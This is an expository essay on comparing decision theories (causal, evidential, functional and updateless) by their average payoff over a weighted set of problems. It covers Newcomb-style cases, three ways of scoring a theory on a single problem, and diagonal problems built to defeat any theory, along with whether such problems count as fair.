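# Ranking decision theories by expected performance over a realistic distribution of problems

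## Decision theories, the problems that divide them, and the proposal to rank them by average payoff

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox view is that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. For example, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1/4 chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 3/4.

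Philosophers who accept all of this still disagree about which probabilities to use. An act can be good evidence for some state of affairs without helping to cause it. This distinction makes no difference in most everyday choices, but in some problems it makes a very large difference, and the rival theories recommend different acts. For any of these theories, someone can construct a problem on which followers of a rival theory earn more. One response is to rank theories by the average payoff of the agents who follow them, over the problems that agents are likely to meet, instead of looking for a theory that does best on every problem.

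### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. When she compares her options, she holds fixed whatever her act cannot influence, including the past. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. She treats each option as news about the world and picks the one she would be most pleased to hear.

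Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group, proposed a more recent theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to an action. An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of that function wherever it is computed, including in the mind of someone predicting her. They illustrate this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. On this view, an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her are linked in the same way, so imagining a different decision means imagining a different prediction too.

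The definition is incomplete. As the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz points out, the FDT agent must suppose that a function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. This supposition is mathematically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under it. They identify this as the main open question for the theory. It causes little trouble in the standard cases below, because those cases stipulate who is modelling whom.

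All three are decision theories in the strict sense of general rules about which options are rational. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest bottle of wine is following a procedure, and her choices may or may not be rational according to CDT. Someone can believe that CDT is the correct theory and still think it wise to follow some other procedure, as the next problem shows.

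### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument between the theories concerns a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what she will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to one-box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor has since left. Dollars stand in for utility throughout.

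An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If she one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, and she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is only 1% likely to be full, and she can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes, since she expects $979,000 more from it than from two-boxing.

A CDT agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty. If *q* is her probability that it is full, nothing she does now can change *q*, so one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She takes both boxes because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. An FDT agent one-boxes, like the EDT agent, but her reason is that the predictor's model of her gives the same answer she does, so she considers only the worlds in which the prediction (nearly always) matches her choice.

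With these sums, one-boxers average more than two-boxers as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate for both groups.

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that agents who one-box end up much richer than agents who two-box, that everyone can see this in advance, and that a theory of how to pursue one's aims ought to be good at achieving them, so rationality cannot require two-boxing. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people.

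This is already an argument from average payoff. Single results could not support it, since about 1% of one-boxers get nothing and about 1% of two-boxers get $1,001,000. The one-boxer is comparing average payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 over many runs. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly measure agents by the utility one would expect them to attain on average if they faced the dilemma repeatedly. But this average covers repetitions of only one problem, so anyone making the argument must also explain why that problem should decide which theory is better.

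Newcomb's problem also shows that a theory can favor adopting a decision procedure that will later make what the theory counts as the wrong choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction. She would accept at once, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box, even though CDT counts one-boxing as the wrong choice once the prediction has been made.

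### Four more test cases

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are clear, and the predictor puts $1 million in one of them only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since they already know what the boxes contain. An FDT agent takes only the million, and it is usually there because the predictor expected that choice.

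The twin prisoner's dilemma puts an agent and her exact psychological double in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT agents reason that defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so they defect and leave with $1,000 each. EDT and FDT agents cooperate and leave with $1,000,000 each.

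In the usual version of the blackmail problem, a blackmailer who can predict the agent well sends a demand only if she expects the agent to pay. Paying is far less bad for the agent than the threatened harm, so CDT and EDT agents pay once the demand has arrived. An FDT agent refuses, and because the blackmailer can foresee this, she seldom sends that agent a demand.

The smoking lesion works the other way round. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, which people without the lesion get only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. An EDT agent, on the standard reading of the theory, abstains because smoking would be bad news, and gives up $1,000 for nothing. (Some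 defenders of EDT have refined it so that the agent smokes, but their versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

FDT agents do well in all of these cases, which is a large part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for the theory, but critics are not persuaded. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay that tries to reconcile the two camps, the philosopher William MacAskill sees a decisive objection to FDT in cases where it recommends that an agent accept a loss to benefit other versions of herself that she has no reason to think exist. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, calls the recommendation "insane". The essay suggests that the two camps may want different things from a decision theory, which would help explain why such examples rarely change anyone's mind.

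### From one problem to a distribution of problems

Winning at a single problem is too easy to be a good test of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a reliable predictor pays only the agents who follow this rule, they will end up richest. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the rule because people already know it "to give bad answers in most other dilemmas". That seems right, but "most" is a claim about a whole collection of problems, and it assumes some way of counting them. They also note that, by average utility, CDT beats EDT in some dilemmas and loses in others, and they recommend FDT as the theory that maximizes utility "more reliably" than either. That recommendation also requires a view about which dilemmas count.

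The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* argues that one decision theory can only be better than another for certain classes of problems. If two theories really differ, there must be some situation in which their followers act differently. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent in that situation and puts $1,000,000 in an envelope only if the simulated agent acts as a follower of the second theory would. Followers of the first theory then miss the million, and anyone can build such a case against any theory. The post adds that the class of interest is presumably the problems one is "actually likely to face in the real world".

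The same proposal came up in a dispute about fairness on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the informal work on decision theory has appeared. The dispute concerned Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor, work out the prediction, and then choose knowing what is in the opaque box, which tempts her to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure, and fair if it responds only to their choices or to predictions of them. In a question asked around the start of 2019 and listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, a member called Chris_Leong worried that this variant might be unfair, because the predictor can foresee the choices only of agents whose algorithms are simple enough.

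One participant answered that the problem is worth solving whether or not it counts as fair, because it captures something about real bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number if the two add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. A player who knows that her opponent can predict her perfectly may write 9, confident that the opponent will foresee this and write 1. The opponent then gets less despite being the better predictor. The participant suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the actual distribution of decision problems that people, or their AI systems, can expect to face, rather than defining a class of fair problems that excludes such cases.

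Chris_Leong defended the older approach by arguing that studying classes of fair problems had produced real theories, including CDT. The two also disagreed about whether there is any trade-off. The participant argued that if one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well on the rest, a third theory could identify the problem and switch between them. Chris_Leong's intuition was that doing well on one kind of problem means doing badly on the other. Switching would work if the agent could always tell which problem she was in, and if her payoff never depended on what she would do in a different one. The envelope case violates the second condition, so at least some trade-offs are real.

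The proposal fits in one line. For a decision theory T,

V(T) = Σₚ weight(p) × payoff(T, p)

where the sum runs over every problem p in some class. V(T) is the expected performance of T, and the theory with the highest V ranks first. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is the special case in which Newcomb's problem carries all the weight.

Suppose instead that the class contains Newcomb's problem with weight *w* and the smoking lesion with weight 1 − *w*. EDT agents earn $979,000 more than CDT agents on the first and $1,000 less on the second, so EDT ranks above CDT whenever 979,000*w* > 1,000(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is above 1/980. FDT agents match the better of the two on each problem, so FDT ranks first at any weights, tying only if one problem has zero weight. Weights matter when no theory in the comparison does at least as well as its rivals on every problem, so they matter for FDT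 as well once the class includes a problem that pays only alphabetical agents.

The formula requires a payoff function, a class of problems, and the weights. The choice of payoff function can change which theory ranks higher. In the smoking lesion, smokers die of cancer more often than abstainers, so a plain comparison of the two groups would favour EDT. CDT has its $1,000 advantage only if the comparison is between what the same agent, with the same chance of having the lesion, would receive under each theory. The payoffs must also share a scale. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they cannot be compared between people without further assumptions, so the simplest course is to use one agent's utilities throughout. As for the class of problems, the dispute over Agent Simulates Predictor was about whether to exclude a problem as unfair.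 Under the formula, excluding a problem is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* explained the need for weights with the game of paper, stone, scissors. No play is best against every opponent, so a player has to ask which does best on average. If she assumes that the opponent picks each play equally often, all three tie. If she instead counts 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors in a hundred of the opponent's games, scissors is slightly better than the other two. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, it averages 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03 a game, against −0.01 for paper and −0.02 for stone. But if she then always plays scissors, the opponent will notice and switch to stone, and the weights she measured will no longer hold.

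Other commenters on the post disagreed about what the weights should represent. One wanted the theory that does best under the true distribution of futures. Another objected that no such distribution exists, because probabilities describe what someone knows and change as she learns. The first replied that it does exist, even if nobody knows it and we can only approximate it. Commenters also debated how much weight Newcomb's problem should get. One thought it might be right to accept a theory that does badly on this problem, which people are unlikely to face, if the theory does better on common problems that look similar. The reply was that people face weaker versions of it all the time, since others routinely treat them according to an estimate of what they would do. Which of the two is right depends on how often such estimates affect what an agent receives, how accurate they are, and how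 much is at stake.

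## How to score a decision theory on a single problem

The formula for V(T) takes payoff(T, p) as given, but decision theorists disagree about what a theory earns on a single problem, even when they agree about how much money each agent ends up with. In the mixture of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, EDT ranked above CDT when Newcomb's problem had a weight above 1/980. Under a second way of scoring the same problems, CDT ranks first whatever the weights are, and under a third, EDT always does.

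### Decision theory as an experiment

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist. The scientist varies the treatment (the independent variable), measures patients' outcomes (the dependent variable), and controls for anything else that might affect them. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, by varying how agents choose and using the problem's description to work out how they would fare.

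Greene takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules of play by their results. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either, and players who pick at random match half the time. Most people name heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

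A decision problem usually describes what the agent believes, and her beliefs may be false. In his original statement of Newcomb's problem, Nozick says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine how much money anyone gets. Greene's solution is to construct what he calls an idealized experimental resolution. The theorist lists all the agent's beliefs that bear on the choice, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what. He then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that an event she considers 99% likely really has a 99% chance of happening, and works out the average results there. Greene also gives the agents unlimited power to calculate, and excludes cases that reward or punish an agent for the theory she holds. Some problems may have no such situation, but he sees no reason for this to affect our judgement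 of the others.

The remaining choice is whether the experiment's independent variable is the act or the decision theory. Greene thinks most of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about this choice.

### Three scores for the same problem

Act-level scoring compares the available acts and holds fixed everything they do not cause. In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does in a CDT agent's own reasoning.

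A second method compares the average winnings of agents who choose each act, controlling only for facts that the act gives no evidence about. This lets the prediction vary with the act, so one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Greene points out that such an experiment would establish a correlation, not an effect, but this should not trouble defenders of EDT, who already deny that rational choice depends on causal relationships.

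Theory-level scoring compares decision theories by counting all the effects of having each one. A predictor who studies the agent will usually fill the box if the agent's theory recommends one-boxing, so having that theory causes the agent to be rich. The averages are again $990,000 for a one-boxing theory and $11,000 for a two-boxing theory.

The last two methods agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on the transparent version, where the agent sees what the boxes contain before she chooses. Her act is then no longer evidence about their contents, and among agents who have seen the same thing, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. The theory-level score still counts the effect of her theory on whether the million was there. If the predictor is 99% accurate, FDT agents average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, since they take the $1,000 when the other box is empty. CDT and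 EDT agents average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The smoking lesion separates them in the other direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and abstainers average $990,000, exactly as in Newcomb's problem. But adopting a theory doesn't change who has the lesion. The same share of each theory's followers will get cancer, so those whose theory recommends smoking will be $1,000 better off. Greene considers this a better argument for smoking than the usual appeal to intuition.

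The table shows the higher-scoring choice in each case and the size of its lead.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, million visible | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-level score | two-boxing, $1,000 | two-boxing, $1,000 | smoking, $1,000 |
| Average conditional on the act | one-boxing, $979,000 | two-boxing, $1,000 | abstaining, $979,000 |
| Theory-level score | one-boxing, $979,000 | one-boxing, $979,010 | smoking, $1,000 |

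CDT agents make every choice in the top row, EDT agents (on the standard reading) every choice in the middle row, and FDT agents every choice in the bottom row. In the mixture of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, CDT therefore scores $1,000 more than EDT under act-level scoring, and EDT scores $979,000 more than CDT under conditional averages, however the two problems are weighted. The ranking depends on the weights only under theory-level scoring, where EDT leads if Newcomb's problem has a weight above 1/980.

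Greene's version of theory-level scoring depends on when the prediction is made, because his experiment starts when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it. Comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers would then measure something else, such as the merits of whatever process generated these agents. The agent's theory can still affect only whether she picks up the extra $1,000, so two-boxing theories score higher. FDT recommends one-boxing regardless of when the prediction was made.

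### Decision problems as functions

In *Coherent Care*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski defines a decision problem so that it includes the effects of how the agent decides. He uses the term "decision-point" for an agent's beliefs and preferences together with the actions open to her, which many philosophers would call a decision problem. For Demski, a decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions, and a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world together with the agent's utility in that world. The function that defines a decision problem is stochastic, so the same procedure may lead to different worlds on different runs. To find payoff(T, p), one puts the procedure that T recommends into the problem p and averages the utilities over many runs.

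In Newcomb's problem, the function calls the procedure once to predict what the agent would do, fills the box accordingly, and calls it again for the real choice. A problem may call the procedure at decision points the agent never reaches, but it has no access to the procedure's source code. The prediction and the choice come from the same procedure, so this is theory-level scoring by construction. The date of the prediction makes no difference, since even a prediction made before the agent's birth is a call to the same procedure. Demski's scoring differs from Greene's on this point and agrees with FDT.

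The definition also lets us check whether an agent's beliefs about a problem would be true if she were in it. Suppose that half the population has the smoking lesion, and that the agent believes smokers get cancer 99% of the time and abstainers 1% of the time. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke, with or without the lesion, and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50% of them get cancer, so the belief about smokers is false. Demski concludes that a CDT agent who knows how she and others like her choose must either reject the statistics or deny that they apply to her. The same arithmetic applies if everyone follows a version of EDT that recommends abstaining, because half of the abstainers will then get cancer. Any procedure that gives the same answer to people with and without the lesion will break the correlation. If the lesion instead works through an urge to smoke that people notice in themselves,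 the procedure could respond to the urge. But once an agent knows how strong her urge is, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice, and EDT no longer gives her a reason to abstain (the "tickle defence" of EDT).

Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the agent's beliefs match what happens with that procedure in place. He offers two ways to make this precise, both of which assume that the agent has no memory of earlier calls.

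In *observation calibration*, each call comes with an observation *o*, such as "the large box is full". The agent's probability for any proposition X at that call must equal the true probability P(X | *o*), and her utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. This requirement does not apply if *o* has probability zero. In *subjective-state calibration*, the observation is the agent's entire state of belief. The probabilities in that state must match the frequencies across all runs in which the state occurs at some call.

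The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is calibrated in the first sense. An agent who sees a full box believes that it is full, which is true in every world where it is full. In its simplest form, the problem is not calibrated in the second sense for agents who take both boxes, because the predictor has to imagine such an agent looking at a full box. The belief "this box is full" therefore occurs in runs where the real box is empty. Demski can repair the problem by having the agent believe instead that the box appears full and that she may exist only in the predictor's imagination. But this gives her a new reason to leave the $1,000. If she is the imagined agent, her choice determines whether the real one gets the million.

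Demski leans towards observation calibration because it covers more problems. If procedures are judged by their average performance on such problems, updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, gives the best procedure for each one. A UDT agent uses her initial probabilities to work out in advance the best overall policy for responding to anything she might observe, and then follows it. Demski admits that no single procedure is best on every observation-calibrated problem, because a decision problem in his sense does not supply the initial probabilities and each procedure must include its own.

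Demski compares two procedures only on problems that are calibrated for both. This excludes the smoking lesion, as usually described, from the comparison between CDT and EDT. In most cases he counts miscalibration in a procedure's favour, because an agent who follows the procedure will never face the problem that is supposed to count against it. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, had resisted this kind of move by arguing that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents who lack self-knowledge. Demski replies that nobody would deliberately design an agent with this flaw, and that agents ought to learn about their own behaviour over time. This reply is good if the aim is to design an ideal agent, but weaker if the aim is to rank theories over the problems that agents really meet, because people are often wrong about themselves and their circumstances. Demski says that calibration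 is not always a realistic assumption, and would eventually like to replace it with guarantees about how agents learn.

### Is choosing a metric as hard as choosing a theory?

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better, even on a particular problem. He suspects that choosing a metric is about as hard as choosing a theory, because anyone with a plausible metric can easily find the matching theory, and vice versa. The table above seems to illustrate this well, with one theory for each row.

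The LessWrong post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is any fact about which decision theory is better. It lists eight things the question could mean. We could be asking how an agent would do if a miracle overrode her programming at the moment of choice. CDT does better in that case, because the prediction no longer tracks what she does. We could be asking whether actual agents who choose as a theory recommends do better than those who don't, and then EDT wins in Newcomb's problem more or less by definition. We could also be asking what would happen if the miracle came earlier, when someone specified the agent's programming, or which programmers produce the most successful agents. The post argues that once we have said exactly which of these we want to know, there is nothing left to debate, and it compares arguing about the best decision theory to arguing about the best programming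 language.

A commenter replied that people before modern chemistry might have said the same about rival ways of classifying materials, and would have been wrong. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because everyone could see that chemistry made better predictions and better materials, whereas decision theorists disagree about what counts as doing better. In an essay on rationality and "winning", Jesse Clifton and a co-author take a more moderate position, arguing that good performance gives very little guidance until one adds principles that rest on something other than performance. They think people can choose these principles by reflecting on which ones they find most compelling, as people do in ethics, even if there is no mind-independent fact about which are right.

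Oesterheld's claim would be most damaging if each metric favored the theory built around it, but several theories do worse than their rivals by the standard their own supporters use. A commenter on the post *FDT in an evolutionary environment* says roughly that each metric does favor its own theory: given any formal measure of utility, the best algorithm is whichever one maximizes it, and for expected utility that is EDT. The first part of this argument is true by definition, but the second part doesn't follow from it.

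EDT's supporters complain that two-boxers foreseeably end up poor, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem so do EDT agents, who end up just as poor as CDT agents. As Greene says, followers of some third theory could ask both of them why they aren't rich. EDT comes out ahead only if we average over just the agents who have already seen the same boxes, and its supporters would have to justify that restriction.

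Philosophers have also looked for cases in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents, which would be pointless if average wealth favoured EDT by definition. Frank Arntzenius proposed one, but Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argued in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that it is subtly incoherent. Ian Wells proposed another in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), in which the two groups supposedly have the same opportunities to make money. Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well in all of them. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (2024), Brian Weatherson described a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse.

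CDT has trouble with act-level scoring when the agent's own deliberation is evidence about the facts she is supposed to hold fixed. In Death in Damascus, she must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts almost perfectly, is waiting in the city where he expects her. As she leans towards Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death is there, so Aleppo looks better. As she then leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. Greene suggests that there may be no stable act-level score here. Theory-level scores are easy to find because nearly everyone dies, so the theories tie unless one city is a more pleasant place to spend the last day. If the agent can pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin decide, half of those who pay will survive, so theories that recommend paying score higher. Schwarz also discusses two 2021 papers, one by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and one by Dmitri Gallow,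 which argue that CDT gives bad recommendations in certain sequences of choices.

Even theories designed for success can fail by that standard. Greene examines Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", on which an agent sticks to plans she has already made. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she learns of the prediction only when she is offered the boxes, so she has no plan to follow and takes both. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory avoids this by telling her to follow the strategy she would have bound herself to given her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. But if she evaluates strategies by their effects, committing to one-box helps only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, the commitment gains her about $999,000 if she is located before the prediction and costs her $1,000 otherwise, so she one-boxes only if she initially assigns a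 probability above 1 in 1,000 to being located before it. It is hard to see how an agent without any evidence could arrive at such a probability.

Schwarz describes a similar problem for FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one, and FDT agents live much worse lives than CDT agents. On Greene's scoring this counts against FDT, because the agent's theory did not cause her father's decision. Demski's definition allows a problem to call the same procedure for both father and child. In that problem, a procedure that declined to have children would usually leave no child to benefit.

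Oesterheld is therefore too quick to suggest that metrics and theories match easily. Choosing a metric eliminates some theories, leaves several others, and can count against the theory it was meant to support. But he seems right that no metric is neutral. Even if everyone agreed to score theories instead of acts, they would have to say what is allowed to vary with the theory, and their answers would reflect the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks only causal effects matter will hold an ancient prediction fixed, as Greene does, while someone who accepts the reasoning behind FDT will let it vary.

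### Why score theories at all?

Greene mainly argues that rationality should not be a handicap. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all prevent an agent from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to think that her rationality could too. If we give everyone the same goals and remove all differences in luck, beliefs and ability, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. He rejects the complaint that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because she rewards agents she expects to one-box, regardless of whether one-boxing is irrational.

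Greene also points out that anyone who studies agents with limited time and brainpower already has to score theories. An act has the same results however it is chosen, so comparing acts cannot show whether a method of choosing is too slow or difficult to use. For such agents, he would specify a set of decision problems, a level of cognitive ability and a time limit, and prefer the theories with the best weighted average of success, which is essentially V(T).

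Demski thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, much as an animal's organs work together to keep it alive, and he thinks good advice should not set those decisions against one another. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full is working against her own interest in finding them full. He therefore rejects the compromise that CDT is right about acts and UDT is right about policies. His argument depends on the assumption that the decisions share a purpose. Demski allows that an agent may care only about what happens in the real world, and not about what would have happened had things gone differently. Such an agent could reasonably decide case by case.

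Causal decision theorists reply that theory-level scoring gives agents credit for the wrong thing. Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The typical one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the typical two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000. The one-boxer is richer because she had much better options, and she took the worse of them. Schwarz states the underlying principle as a rule that agents should not choose an act when they know of a specific alternative that would leave them better off. Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* gives a similar reply on behalf of a CDT agent who keeps choosing to receive electric shocks. The reply is that all the outcomes typically available to agents like her involve a shock, so she need not be embarrassed about picking the milder one. Elga adds that opponents could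 dispute what "available" means.

The reply convincingly explains why one-boxers are rich. It does not show that we should ignore opportunities when scoring theories, because some of an agent's opportunities are effects of her theory. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count these effects, at least where they result from the agent's own dispositions. On his view, we are then asking which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to maximize its lifetime utility. He thinks CDT agents still do better in another obvious sense, because anyone already facing a blackmailer's demand, or already looking at the million, will get more by following CDT.

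A ranking by expected performance has to use theory-level scoring, which scores a theory by how well agents do when they have it. Under act-level scoring, a CDT agent with accurate beliefs gets the top score on every one-off problem that has a stable score, because she chooses whichever act has the best effects. No weighting of these problems could then rank another theory above CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept theory-level scores as a measure of how useful a theory is to have, and still deny that a high score makes the individual choices rational.

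## Problems built to defeat a given theory, and whether they are unfair

A theory that did at least as well as its rivals on every problem would rank first however the problems were weighted. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do this. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT, or only to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares still hope that some theory matches or beats every rival on fair problems, and they report being unable to construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses.

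Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that every decision theory loses on some problem, and gives a method for constructing such a problem for any given theory.

### A recipe for defeating any theory

A diagonal problem for a theory X refers to X's own recommendation in such a way that following it does worse than some alternative. For example, suppose an agent may take either a clear box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. An organizer has already worked out what X permits in this very problem. He left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and put $2,000 in it if X does not, and the agent knows this.

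If X always permits at least one option, there are three cases. In each of them, some rival theory does better.

| X permits | Opaque box contains | Follower of X gets | Rival recommends | Follower of the rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | the opaque box | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | nothing | nothing | the clear box | $1,000 |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | the clear box | $1,000 |

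If X permits either box, a follower of X may happen to take the clear box, and then nobody does better than she does. But X also permits her to take the empty one, so following X does not guarantee that she does as well as the rival. If she chooses by tossing a coin, she averages $500. We could amend X to require taking the clear box in this problem, but the amended theory is a new theory, and the organizer can build a new problem to defeat it.

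A theory could also avoid defeat by permitting no act at all. Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism, for instance, permits only acts that still look best once the agent supposes she has decided on them, and in some problems no act meets this condition. Skalse does not count such a theory as satisfactory.

Many theories give different advice to agents with different priors, the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence, so X might permit some of its followers to take the opaque box and forbid others. The organizer then picks one prior and works out what X permits agents with that prior to do. Followers of X with other priors may escape this problem, but he can build one for each of them too.

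In the diagonal problem for FDT, an FDT agent treats her decision as settling what the organizer found when he worked out FDT's advice. If her decision function outputs "opaque", the opaque box is empty and she gets nothing. If it outputs "clear", the opaque box contains $2,000, but she gets only the $1,000 in the clear box. She therefore takes the clear box. A CDT agent facing the same boxes can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take the $2,000. An EDT agent who knows that she does not follow FDT can do the same, because her own choice is then no evidence about what FDT permits.

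CDT's own diagonal problem resembles Death in Damascus. If an agent is sure that CDT forbids taking the opaque box, she is sure that the box is full, so under CDT she should take it. If she is sure that CDT permits taking it, she is sure that it is empty, so under CDT she should leave it. CDT's advice can be consistent only if she is unsure what CDT permits. If she then thinks the opaque box is less than 50% likely to be full, she takes the clear box and misses the $2,000 that the organizer has put in the opaque one.

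Similar problems had appeared in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by drnickbone. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one of the problems, a perfectly truthful being called Omega offers the usual Newcomb boxes, but has filled them after simulating a TDT agent in the same situation. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent one-boxed, and nothing otherwise. A TDT agent reasons that she and the simulated agent will choose alike, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000. If Omega puts more money in the clear box, up to $1,000,000, the others can win up to twice as much as the TDT agent. Randomizing does not help her either, because Omega can offer ten boxes and put the money in the one that a TDT agent is least likely to pick. She then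 has at most a 10% chance of getting the money, while everyone else can work out where it is.

### Definitions of fairness

One response is to exclude diagonal problems as unfair. This requires a definition of fairness that excludes them for a good reason, but they seem to count as fair under the existing definitions.

In his work on TDT, Yudkowsky defined a class of "decision-determined" problems. In these problems, the only fact about an agent that affects her payoff is what sort of choice she makes in the decisions she actually faces there. Her algorithm, genes and name must not matter. Newcomb's problem is an example.

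The restriction applies to how a problem produces its payoffs, which a record of past results may not reveal. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The choice of vaccine alone could explain this, but it is also possible that everyone who took B had a gene that makes it harmful, and that people without the gene would have been ill for only a day. In that case, the problem depends on people's genes as well as their choices, and someone without the gene would do better to take B.

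Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition also requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that only her behavior in the dilemma at hand affect the outcome. This last condition excludes the mind reader who pays people for what they would do in some other problem.

Greene requires a problem to be "theory-extensional", which means that its conditions for reward or punishment must not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, but a problem in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT does not. Greene compares using the demon problem as evidence against CDT to judging a flu treatment worse than a placebo after someone has poisoned all the treated patients and no one else.

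Taken literally, all of these definitions count the diagonal problem for X as fair, at least when the agent's beliefs are accurate. The organizer can fill the boxes without knowing who will choose, and he never inspects the agent. Everyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount. The organizer does use X, but he would use it in the same way if every agent followed some other theory.

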